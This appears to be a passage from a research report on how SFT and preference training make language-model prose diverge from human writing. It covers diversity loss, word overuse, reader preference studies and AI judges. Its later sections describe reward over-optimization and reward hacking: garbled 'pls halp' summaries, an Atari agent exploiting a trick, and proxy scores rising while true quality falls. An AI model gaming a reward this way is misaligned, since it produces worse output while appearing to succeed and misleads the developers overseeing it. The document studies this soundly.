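When a model's outputs become less varied, they differ as a group from human writing, because a thousand people asked for a story would not write a thousand similar ones. They can also become easier to detect, because a detector has fewer patterns to learn. But how similar an answer is to the model's other answers does not show whether it falls outside the range of human-written text.

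Some of the lost variety consisted of errors. A base model's 16 answers to a mathematics problem differ partly because many are wrong, so a model that solves the problem every time will look less diverse. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated their measurements on correct answers only. On one programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it had come from removing errors. The share that remained was 57 to 64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

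Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that only variety among good outputs matters. They call this effective semantic diversity. In its simplest form, it is the number of outputs that are both good enough and different from one another, divided by the number of all outputs:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\text{distinct valid outputs}}{\text{all outputs}}$$

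One study tested base, SFT and preference-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, including the Tülu models, on 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task described the input but left open what the program should do with it. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors, and two programs counted as the same if they gave the same results on every test input. These checks didn't need a language model as a judge, but a language model did rate both quality and similarity for a second set of 100 story prompts.

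Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models were much less diverse than SFT models when quality was ignored, as measured by embeddings for programs and by a language model's similarity ratings for stories. The preference-trained models scored higher on effective diversity, which accounts for quality, by 0.77 standard deviations for programs and 1.54 for stories. Their valid programs were more repetitive than those from the SFT models, but they produced so many more valid programs that their effective diversity was still higher.

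Suppose that 10 of an SFT model's 32 programs run, and 9 of these do different things. Its effective diversity is 9/32, or 28%. If 25 of a preference-trained model's 32 programs run and 15 are distinct, its effective diversity is 47%, even though two in five of its working programs are repeats. Preference training can therefore make good outputs less original and also more common, so both findings can be true. The second effect may matter more to someone who wants many usable ideas from a model. On the question of human range, this pattern is what we would expect from reweighting, which makes good outputs that were rare in the starting model common.

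### Do labelers prefer the overused words?

If preference optimization causes the overuse of words like "underscore", the people who compare responses should prefer texts that contain them. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) suggested that they might, because a labeler in a hurry can judge a text more quickly by its vocabulary than by its content. The evidence was still indirect, and the study's readers seemed to treat "delve" differently from the other words it tested.

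For *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the base and Instruct versions of a small Llama 3.2 model the first halves of almost 10,000 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and had each version write the rest. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of these more often than the original abstracts did. "Underscore", for example, rose 29-fold, from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words.

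Juzek and Ward then had the Instruct model write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts, and selected 30 pairs. The two versions in a pair had the same subject and nearly the same length, but one contained many more of the overused words. They left out versions with the best-known "AI words", including "delve", because many readers had learned to dislike them. The 400 participants came from English-speaking countries in Africa and Southeast Asia, since technology companies often hire labelers in the Global South.

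The participants chose the version with more overused words 52.4% of the time. With 4,039 usable ratings, this preference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is very weak. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it corresponds to a reward gap of ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.1 points.

Strong optimization can turn a weak preference into a large effect. Under the ideal formula, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the favored version over the other by e^(0.1/β). This factor is about 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 28 at β = 0.03, which is close to the rise in "underscore". But the gap of 0.1 applies to a whole set of words, so a single word probably contributes much less. Either the optimization was very strong, the reward model's scores overstated people's preferences, or something besides human preferences also contributed.

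SFT is an obvious candidate, and this study cannot rule it out because it had no checkpoint between the base model and the finished one. Juzek and Ward considered preference training the most plausible cause partly because nobody had shown that instruction tuning leads to overused words. That reason is weak because the style of Tülu 3 seems to change a lot during SFT. Their experiment shows that labelers could push a model toward these words, but not how much of the overuse they caused. They suggest OLMo for further work, and its checkpoints would let researchers count the words after each stage.

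### Who wrote the fine-tuning data

In most of these studies, the SFT examples came from other finished models. The AlpacaFarm models were trained on outputs from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained on human feedback. Olmo 3 Think was trained on outputs from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Olmo 3 Instruct partly on outputs from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. When a model trained this way starts to sound like a chatbot after SFT, it may be copying a style that the source models acquired through preference optimization.

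This would also explain why Lee and colleagues' detector recognized a version of OLMo that had only gone through SFT. Comparing checkpoints would correctly show that the style entered this model during SFT, but not where the style originally came from.

Xu and Zubiaga's results on two tasks hint that the shift depends on who wrote the answers used for SFT. In the task that used a chatbot's answers, both detectors recognized the text more easily after SFT and more easily still after PPO. In the task that used answers written by people, only one detector did better after SFT, and neither did better after PPO. Xu and Zubiaga suggest that the instruction models picked up the features of machine-written text during training. But the tasks also differed in subject, amount of computer code, training method and source of preferences, any of which could explain the contrast.

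The preference stage has a similar problem: language models made the comparisons in AlpacaFarm, and some of Olmo 3's DPO pairs came from judgments by GPT models. A change at this stage may therefore reflect what language models prefer, which could include text that resembles their own. In the studies described here, only Juzek and Ward asked people which text they preferred, and they did not train a model on the answers.

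Anand and colleagues call for controlled experiments that vary one factor at a time and keep the base model fixed. Such an experiment could start with a base model trained only on text from before chatbots became common. Researchers would fine-tune one copy on human answers, another on the base model's own best answers, and a third on a preference-trained chatbot's answers. All three sets of answers would respond to the same prompts and be matched for length.

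Each copy would then be trained with DPO on pairs of its own outputs. People would choose the better output in each pair for one arm, while a control arm would use random choices to keep the training procedure but remove the preferences. After every stage, the researchers would use detectors, reward scores and diversity measures to compare the model's answers with several hundred human answers to each prompt.

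One way to test which stage causes the shift is to use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train one copy of a model on chatbot answers and another on human answers, then apply direct preference optimization (DPO) with the preferred answers chosen either by people or at random. If the style is inherited, only the copy trained on chatbot answers should sound like a chatbot after SFT. If imitation itself causes the shift, the copy trained on human answers should also move away from human writing at that stage. If human preferences cause it, that copy should stay close to human writing until DPO, then move away only when people choose the preferred answers. The experiment would be affordable with a 7-billion-parameter model, and the hardest part would probably be collecting enough good human answers.

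## Whether human readers prefer model outputs to human writing

In an early RLHF experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers preferred summaries of Reddit posts by models trained on human feedback to the posters' own. A model of about 13 billion parameters with only supervised fine-tuning won 43% of these comparisons, while a model a tenth of that size that also learned from human feedback won 61%. After a correction for length, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback still won about 65%.

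The posters' summaries were easy to beat because they were afterthoughts and because the posters, unlike the model, had never learned what the labelers were looking for. These win rates show that preference training can produce summaries that labelers prefer to casual human writing. Even that advantage depended on limiting the optimization, since labelers liked the summaries less when Stiennon and colleagues optimized the reward much harder.

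### Trained writers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, used much stronger human writers. They recruited 28 people from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing and paid them $75 per excerpt, with no deadline. Each excerpt was at most 450 words long and imitated one of 50 award-winning authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed outline of the content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

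The same 28 writers, along with 516 college-educated general readers, then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. In one task they chose the better-written excerpt, and in another they also saw the author's original and chose the closer imitation. For 30 of the authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on the author's complete works, leaving out the passages to be imitated, and repeated both tasks with its output.

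The paper reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. For the MFA writers' judgments of quality, the ratio was 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eightfold preference for human text. But if readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, this ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt, p/(1 − p), by the odds of choosing the human one, (1 − p)/p. It is therefore the square of the ordinary odds:

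$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2, \qquad p = \frac{\sqrt{\text{OR}}}{1+\sqrt{\text{OR}}}$$

A ratio of 0.13 means the writers chose the AI excerpt over the human one about 27% of the time. Applying the same conversion to the fine-tuned models reproduces the win rates the paper reports. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt.

| AI text and question | MFA writers | General readers |
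|---|---|---|
| Prompted, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted, closer to the author | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, better written | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned, closer to the author | 74% | 80% |

The two groups disagreed about quality when the models were only prompted, but both preferred the AI excerpts after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning was supervised imitation of published books, with no further preference training, and it made the text look more human. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The AI text that readers liked best was therefore also the hardest to tell from human text, which is some evidence against the idea that a model has to move beyond human writing to please people more.

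The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is confounded because the prompted texts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned texts came from GPT-4o alone and covered 30. The fine-tuned models had also learned from an author's entire work, whereas the MFA writers had only 20 samples. The human excerpts were themselves imitations, so the results don't show that anyone would prefer a model's imitation of Han Kang to Han Kang's own writing.

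Clichés explain part of the disagreement over the prompted texts. The MFA writers were less likely to choose texts that Pangram rated as more likely to be AI-generated, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers were not less likely to choose such texts.

General readers also agreed with one another much less than the MFA writers did. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning complete agreement. For the quality of prompted texts, it was 0.41 among the writers and 0.08 among general readers. Given how often each group chose the AI text, two writers would agree on roughly 77% of pairs and two general readers on roughly 55%. The general readers' 57% is a reliable average, but it reflects a slight preference on most pairs rather than a shared view of which texts were better.

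Reward models can separate AI text from human text almost perfectly even when readers only slightly prefer one. Suppose the true reward is 0.3 points higher for the AI excerpt in every pair. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 57% of readers would choose the AI excerpt, but a reward model that had learned this gap exactly would score it higher in every pair.

### Short pieces and casual readers

In most tests with ordinary readers and short texts, AI writing has a small advantage. In *Bot or not*, a preprint by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, 1,498 adults each read one story by either a person or ChatGPT. They rated ChatGPT's stories as better and more absorbing. The published study had 1,682 participants and six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers'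 tastes* (2026), the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement.

The large number of readers only partly makes up for the small number of stories, because with three on each side, one dull human story could produce the whole difference. Another comparison used a pool of 200 stories that students and ChatGPT wrote from similar prompts. Its 380 readers found the two kinds equally novel and entertaining, but they found ChatGPT's stories less absorbing, apparently because those stories contained fewer personal pronouns.

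In March 2026 *The New York Times* published a quiz with five pairs of passages. According to the blog post *Problems with AI prose*, the newspaper gave passages by famous writers to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it to write its own version of each. More than 86,000 readers took part, and 54% preferred the AI text, according to a revision of Chakrabarty and colleagues' paper. Readers split evenly on a passage from Cormac McCarthy's novel *Blood Meridian*.

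Claude drew level with McCarthy while working from his passage, so the quiz tested whether a model could rewrite a good paragraph attractively, which is easier than inventing one. Claude had also picked the human passages, and the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) objects that not all of them are especially good. FlowingData (2026), a site about data visualization, points out that isolated short passages don't require sustained coherence and predicts that longer texts would favor human writers for now.

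The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a similar test on his blog with eight stories of about 350 words, some by AI and some by award-winning authors. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers preferred the AI stories and could not reliably identify them. Readers of an author's blog presumably like the genre, so lack of interest probably doesn't explain the result. However, with so few stories, the result depends heavily on the choice of each one.

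How the AI text is selected also matters. In one experiment, readers could not distinguish AI poems from human ones when a person had picked the best of the model's attempts, but they could when the AI poems were chosen at random. Picking the best is a form of best-of-n sampling with a human judge, and it can make a model's typical output look better than it is.

Results for nonfiction vary as well. In *Data Journalist Agent* (2026), 53 reviewers compared published human articles with articles that an AI agent had built from datasets. Thirty-nine preferred the agent's version, 13 preferred the human one and one called it a tie. The agent's largest advantage was in transparency, because its articles link each sentence to its evidence. These links are useful, but they don't improve the prose, and reviewers could have used them to identify the agent's articles. The agent clearly beat pieces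 from *The Economist* but only tied with *The Pudding*, whose designers spend weeks on each article.

*A moral Turing test* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, asked people how much they agreed with justifications for moral and other choices. They showed no overall preference for human or model justifications, although they identified the source more often than chance, but in fewer than 75% of cases. With short stories, readers could not identify the source but rated the AI stories higher.

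### Longer texts and closer reading

Readers have little chance to tire of a style in a few hundred words. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 avid readers to read roughly the first 8,000 words of recent novels in two English versions. One was the published translation from French, Polish or Japanese, and the other came from AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which translated, reviewed and revised each passage. Each of the 15 novels had two readers, who started with different versions and did not know which was which. A day later, the readers compared the two versions again, side by side, in passages of about 300 words.

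After reading the full excerpts, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 cases, or 63%. In the close reading, they preferred it in 522 of 772, or 68%. Only the second result is statistically significant, but the two rates are nearly the same, and the first is based on just 30 judgments. So the experiment mainly shows where the preference came from, and doesn't show that close reading changed readers' minds much.

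Readers marked phrases they found good or poor. They marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of the AI passages and 12% of the human ones. A typical excerpt had about 26 passages, so its reader would meet around 11 weak ones in the AI version and three in the human version. In one weak AI passage, the AI translator wrote that a man's "legs refuse obedience", while the human translator wrote that they "won't do what they're told to". A test with only one short passage has a good chance of missing such lapses.

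The AI version's share of close-reading choices ranged from 4% to 88% across books. Both readers of *Hooked*, the novel with the highest share, preferred the AI version. The two readers of a book chose the same full version in only six of 15 cases. Translation is a limited test of writing because the original author supplied the plot, the characters and most of the imagery. But it holds the content fixed, which most story comparisons don't.

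Models may compare less well with human writers in languages other than English. In a small follow-up with two novels, five readers compared human and model translations into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese, and preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages. One Polish reader was certain whether a human or a model had produced the text after reading a tenth of it.

People's judgments can also change when they think about a text for longer. Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, collected immediate and reflective judgments of AI stories from 115 readers. Reflection substantially changed the ratings and how much readers agreed. A labeler who works through comparisons quickly gives immediate judgments, while someone who recommends a novel to a friend after finishing it gives something closer to a reflective one.

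Each participant in *Bot or not* read a single story, so nobody could notice that a model tells similar stories repeatedly. A reader has no reason to mind the word "tapestry" in one GPT-4o text, but at the rate that Reinhart and colleagues found, it would appear in four or five texts out of 20. Reward models can't detect this repetition either, because they score each response on its own.

Exposure to model outputs during the experiment might explain some of the gap between experts and lay readers. Based on the numbers Chakrabarty and colleagues give, each MFA writer made about 51 judgments on average and each general reader about 18, so the writers had more chances to learn the models' habits. An experiment that had general readers judge 50 pairs and tracked their choices over time would help separate the effect of exposure from that of the writers' training. None of the reader studies described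 here did this.

### What readers believe about the author

Sears and Weisberg told half of their participants that a person had written the story they read and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of which had written it. Participants gave higher ratings when they believed a person had written the story. AI stories labeled as human-written received the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). In two further experiments, 905 people tried to guess the author and did no better than chance. Those who reported more expertise with AI guessed better, but those who reported more expertise with fiction did not.

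Other experiments mostly agree on the direction of the effect. The psychology news site PsyPost describes experiments in which thousands of people read poems and stories by ChatGPT, some of them believing that a person had written the text. Ratings fell when readers thought the author was a machine, regardless of genre, point of view or emotional tone. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), Meredith Martin and Wouter Haverals asked 556 people which of two texts better captured a given style, and sometimes swapped the authorship labels. The same text received significantly different ratings depending on its label, according to the university's center for digital humanities, Princeton CDH (2025).

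One exception is *Know Your Author* (2026), which found no significant difference in ratings between short stories labeled as human-written, labeled as AI-written or left unlabeled. The average ratings were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 respectively, so stories with the human label scored about a seventh of a standard deviation higher than those with the AI label. With only about 250 participants across the three groups, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

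Readers also guess who wrote a text when nobody tells them. In 28 of Ferstler and colleagues' 30 comparisons, the reader believed that the version they preferred was the human one, although only 17 of the 30 guesses were right. The belief may have shaped the preference, or readers may have assumed that the better text must be human. Some relied on popular ideas about AI writing, such as its supposed overuse of em dashes, which didn't help. Even in a blind test, an expert who dislikes AI prose and recognizes it may be judging the author as well as the text.

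Blind tests are the right way to judge whether the text itself is better, but they are less useful for predicting what people will choose to read. Dan Holloway, news editor of a self-publishing association, describes a study of more than 14,000 self-published books, run by Tuhin Chakrabarty, who also ran the MFA experiment. According to Holloway's *News Summary*, titles with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. Covers, marketing and an author's existing audience also affect sales, so the lower sales don't show that buyers noticed the prose.

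### A reward learned from experts' edits

If experts and general readers prefer different writing, a reward model will reflect the preferences of whichever group supplied its data. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* used expert data, drawn from a collection of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, making about eight changes to each. The collection also includes a score from 1 to 10 for each paragraph before and after editing. A small language model learned to pick the edited version and to predict the scores.

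Edits give a reward model information that comparisons lack. An editor replaces the poor parts of a model's draft, so the preferred text includes words the model did not write and lies partway between the model's writing and the editor's.

To test it, the paper combined five existing datasets into a benchmark of 4,729 judgments. The table shows how often the edit-trained model, GPT-4o and the AI detector Pangram chose the text people preferred. Guessing would score 50%.

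| Comparison | Judges | Edit-trained model | GPT-4o | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published fiction against AI versions | Experts | 99.8% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Long stories, human and AI | Experts | 80.6% | 56.2% | 72.6% |
| AI drafts and expert edits | Experts | 72.6% | 37.8% | 56.5% |
| Famous authors against MFA imitations | Experts | 67.3% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| Chatbot answers | Public | 51.0% | 55.4% | 48.4% |
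| Average | | 74.3% | 40.9% | 65.0% |

Pangram detects AI text and does not measure quality, yet its average of 65% is higher than those of GPT-4o, the reasoning models o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and a general reward model from the Skywork series. It gets this score by recognizing AI text in comparisons where experts preferred the human text. The benchmark therefore rewards detection as well as taste, and the edit-trained model's 74% average reflects both. Without the first row, that average drops to about 68%. The model's 67% on famous authors against MFA imitations is better evidence of taste, because people wrote both texts.

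The reward model trained on professional writers' edits predicted the public's votes no better than chance. Public votes are noisy, and no system in the test scored above 60% on them. Still, the model seems to have learned very little about what chatbot users vote for from what professional writers cross out. Optimizing a language model for one group's preferences could easily fail to please the other group.

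Nine professional writers then tested the reward model's choices. For each of 100 AI drafts, a fine-tuned model wrote 20 revisions. Without seeing the scores, the writers ranked the original draft, a random revision and the revision with the highest reward. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best, so most of the gain came from selecting the highest-scoring revision rather than from revising. The writers agreed with the reward model 66% of the time overall, but only 55% when the scores were within half a point of each other and 80% when they were more than three points apart.

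The experiment shows that a good reward can identify the better outputs among those a model already produces, as the theory of reweighting would predict.

### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human readers to evaluate text and create preference data. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* links GPT-4o's low score on published fiction to a 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that language models used as judges tend to favor AI-written text.

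One of the paper's examples pairs a passage by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux with an AI version. Ernaux describes a dinner in a smart restaurant in Tours, where the staff treated her and her father with contempt because they had not ordered à la carte. The AI narrator calls the dinner "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The AI judge preferred this version and praised its emotional depth. A professional editor might well cut the quoted sentence, since it explains what the scene already makes clear, and the paper lists unnecessary exposition among the common faults of AI prose.

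The bias varies between judges. On the same set of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 chose the human text 32% of the time and OpenAI's o3 chose it 68% of the time. Showing GPT-4o five examples of expert judgments raised its rate of choosing the human text from 7.5% to 39.5%. These models all date from 2024 and early 2025, but automatic judges also disagreed with readers in Ferstler and colleagues' more recent translation test. A method that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge gave the AI translations an average of 0.996 out of 1 and the human translations 0.920. The AI versions also scored higher on two specialized translation metrics. For individual passages, all three sets of scores had slight to moderate negative correlations with readers' judgments.

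The score was near-perfect partly because the AI agents had revised each passage until it passed a review based on a modified form of the same evaluation method. This explanation doesn't apply to the two specialized metrics, which were not used in the revisions.

Language models can be good judges when the criteria are explicit. In *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 write several answers to each request, each leaving out more of the user's requirements than the last. Human and model judges then ranked the answers by how many requirements they met. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the true order, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 93.6 and people scored 95.7. A judge can do this task by checking a list, and the test included no human-written answers, so it did not measure whether judges prefer AI text.

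Much of what readers value is harder to state as criteria. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million real judgments of texts, including votes, prizes and acceptances by editors, and compared how well two kinds of model predicted those judgments. One learned directly from the texts and outcomes, while the other used only stated criteria, which a language model or a program checked. The stated criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but between 61% and 85% in creative writing, humor and peer review.

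The part that people couldn't describe was larger for judgments involving more people. It shrank when Spangher and colleagues made their preference models rely more on the stated criteria, so emphasizing what people can explain meant capturing less of what they can't. For fiction, a developer who replaces readers with an AI judge and a checklist may get worse results both because the judge favors AI prose and because the checklist omits whatever nobody managed to put into words.

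## Whether reward scores can be trusted beyond the data they were learned from

Human comparisons constrain a reward model's scores only for responses similar to the ones compared. Its scores for other responses are extrapolations. Suppose labelers compared summaries of 20 to 50 words and usually chose the longer one. A rule that adds a point for every ten words fits these choices. So does a rule that does the same up to 50 words but subtracts a point for every ten words beyond that. The two rules agree on every comparison in the data, but the first gives a 200-word summary 20 points and the second gives it −10.

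Both rules would do equally well on further comparisons of the same kind, so testing the reward model on them would not reveal the problem. Optimization exposes it by making high-scoring responses more probable, whether or not the scores are accurate. If the reward model had learned the first rule, the language model would learn to write longer and longer summaries. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write that strong optimization pushes a model toward outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality can dominate the score.

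Stiennon and colleagues found small errors of this kind in their reward models for Reddit summaries. Many of the posts ask for advice, so good summaries often end with a question. The researchers added "What should I do?" to human summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice. The reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the original summary higher only 34% of the time, compared with 75% for the model with 6.7 billion. But the larger model did worse when the researchers compared a post's title with the same title written twice. It scored the single title higher 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller model.

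A reward score is r = q + e, where q is the true quality of the response and e is the reward model's error. When model text scores higher than human text, the difference could come from either term.

### Better play from poor demonstrations

Extrapolation sometimes works very well. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used it to get good play in Atari video games from examples of bad play. They first trained an ordinary game-playing program on the true score, recorded 12 games at different points in its training, and ranked these recordings from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, then fitted a reward to the ranking. A neural network looks at the screen, with the score and remaining lives hidden, and gives each moment of play a number. The totals for two clips, τ₁ and τ₂, predict which clip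 comes from the better game:

$$P(\tau_2 \text{ beats } \tau_1) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{s\in\tau_2}\hat r(s)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_{s\in\tau_1}\hat r(s)\right)+\exp\left(\sum_{s\in\tau_2}\hat r(s)\right)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, but with a sum over moments of play instead of a single score. A new program then learned to play using only this reward, not the true score.

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX |
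|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and scored more than twice as high in four. A program that directly imitated the same recordings scored below the average demonstration in every game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrations in five games when Brown and colleagues replaced the true ranking with the judgments of online workers, who ordered 63 to 88% of the pairs correctly.

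T-REX also learned from recordings of novice human players. It clearly beat the best of them in three of five games, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms. Pac-Man. This is good evidence that a reward learned from flawed human examples can lead to performance beyond those examples, which is what developers hope for from RLHF.

In Hero, the program scored zero, which Brown and colleagues attributed to poor extrapolation and the game's complexity. In Pong, the learned reward favored long games that neither side was clearly winning. The huge score in Q*bert came from a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, that none of the demonstrations contained. It did not come from an accurate reward, since Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward matched the true score poorly on play better than the demonstrations.

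Brown and colleagues could tell their Breakout result from their Hero result only because Atari games keep a true score. They also used that score to pick the best of three training runs to report for each game. A developer training a chatbot has no such score. Extrapolation may also be easier in games. Removing a brick in Breakout is progress whether the player has removed 10 or 100, but vivid adjectives improve only some sentences.

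### When optimization goes too far

For text, the early evidence was less encouraging. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an OpenAI project that later RLHF work built on, reports an experiment with a small model and an artificial reward for positive sentiment. Letting the model move further from its starting point raised the reward but made its text less natural.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization models against one reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked labelers to compare the results with the posters' own summaries. Labelers liked the summaries more after light optimization. As optimization continued, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labelers liked the summaries less. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences.

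The most heavily optimized model was about 250 nats from its starting point, so a typical summary was around 10¹⁰⁸ times as probable as before training. Its summary of a post by a man who wants to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its other summaries follow almost the same template. An employee, a roommate and a landlord all "stubbornly" do something, which is "negatively effecting" some part of life, and most end with a plea such as "pls halp". The summaries still convey roughly what each post was about.

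These summaries are this report's clearest example of preference optimization pushing text outside the range of human writing. They describe a broken fridge and a gymnastics hobby in the same mangled phrases, which no person would do, although a person could misspell "postpones". Readers also disliked the summaries, so text can get a high reward score and be unlike any human's writing without being any better.

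Metrics that aren't learned have this problem too. Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n sampling to optimize ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they optimized their reward models.

Mapping the rise and fall in detail required far more judgments than Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) could afford to buy from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the outputs with the gold model.

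The gold score depended on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, respectively, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model, and β is not the strength of the KL penalty. The first term is the initial gain, and the second is the loss that eventually overtakes it.

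In an example of best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score is d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, or 4 nats, with a gain of 1. It returns to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, where the chosen response is no better than an ordinary one. Reaching 4 nats takes about 147 samples per prompt, and reaching 16 would take about 24 million. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, where this example would still have two thirds of its peak gain. The return to zero is therefore a prediction from the formula, not a result they observed.

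With the same two constants, the reinforcement learning formula would peak at d = e³ ≈ 20, or about 400 nats. Real constants differ between the two methods, but the example shows how much more slowly the logarithm grows. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the text and to degrade it. A given number of nats is therefore not a safe limit for every method.

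Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score and reduced its later decline. Making the language model larger hardly changed the amount of over-optimization. Surprisingly, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model but not the gold score, so it gave the same benefit as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

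Their analysis also shows why random error alone cannot explain the fall. Suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed around zero. Then the expected quality of a response with score r is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = r\,\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q)+\text{Var}(e)}$$

If the variance of quality is 1 and the variance of the error is 0.25, a response that scores 3 has an expected quality of only 2.4. A higher score still means a better response on average. For quality to fall as the score rises, the error must follow a different pattern at high scores than in the training data, as with the 200-word summary. If reward models' errors were only random, model text that outscored human text would usually be better, though by less than the difference in scores.

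### Later tests

Those curves come from older GPT-3 models and a simulated judge, so their constants cannot be applied to a current chatbot. But later experiments with other models and methods have also found the rise and fall.

DPO can run into the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model whose errors it could exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two similar methods on the Reddit summaries, with Pythia models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the strength of the penalty and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the model moved further from its starting point. Under weak penalties, performance peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter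 model deteriorated almost at once. The largest model held up better, and with one of the methods it showed little or no decline.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d, the shape that Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, fitted them about equally well. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but not which formula describes them. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline. A model's accuracy at predicting which response people had preferred had little or no relation to the quality of the text it wrote, so a developer who checks a reward only on held-out comparisons could miss the problem. However, the judge in this experiment was a language model, and GPT-4-class judges have biases.

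More comparisons help, but perhaps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on how far any optimization can raise true quality. If K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the standard deviation of true quality, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, then

$$\text{true gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

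With p = 1, the most generous value, the gain is capped at 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. So 500 times as much data raises the cap by about 37%. With 300,000 comparisons, optimizing beyond about 13 nats cannot raise the cap, even if the learned score keeps rising.

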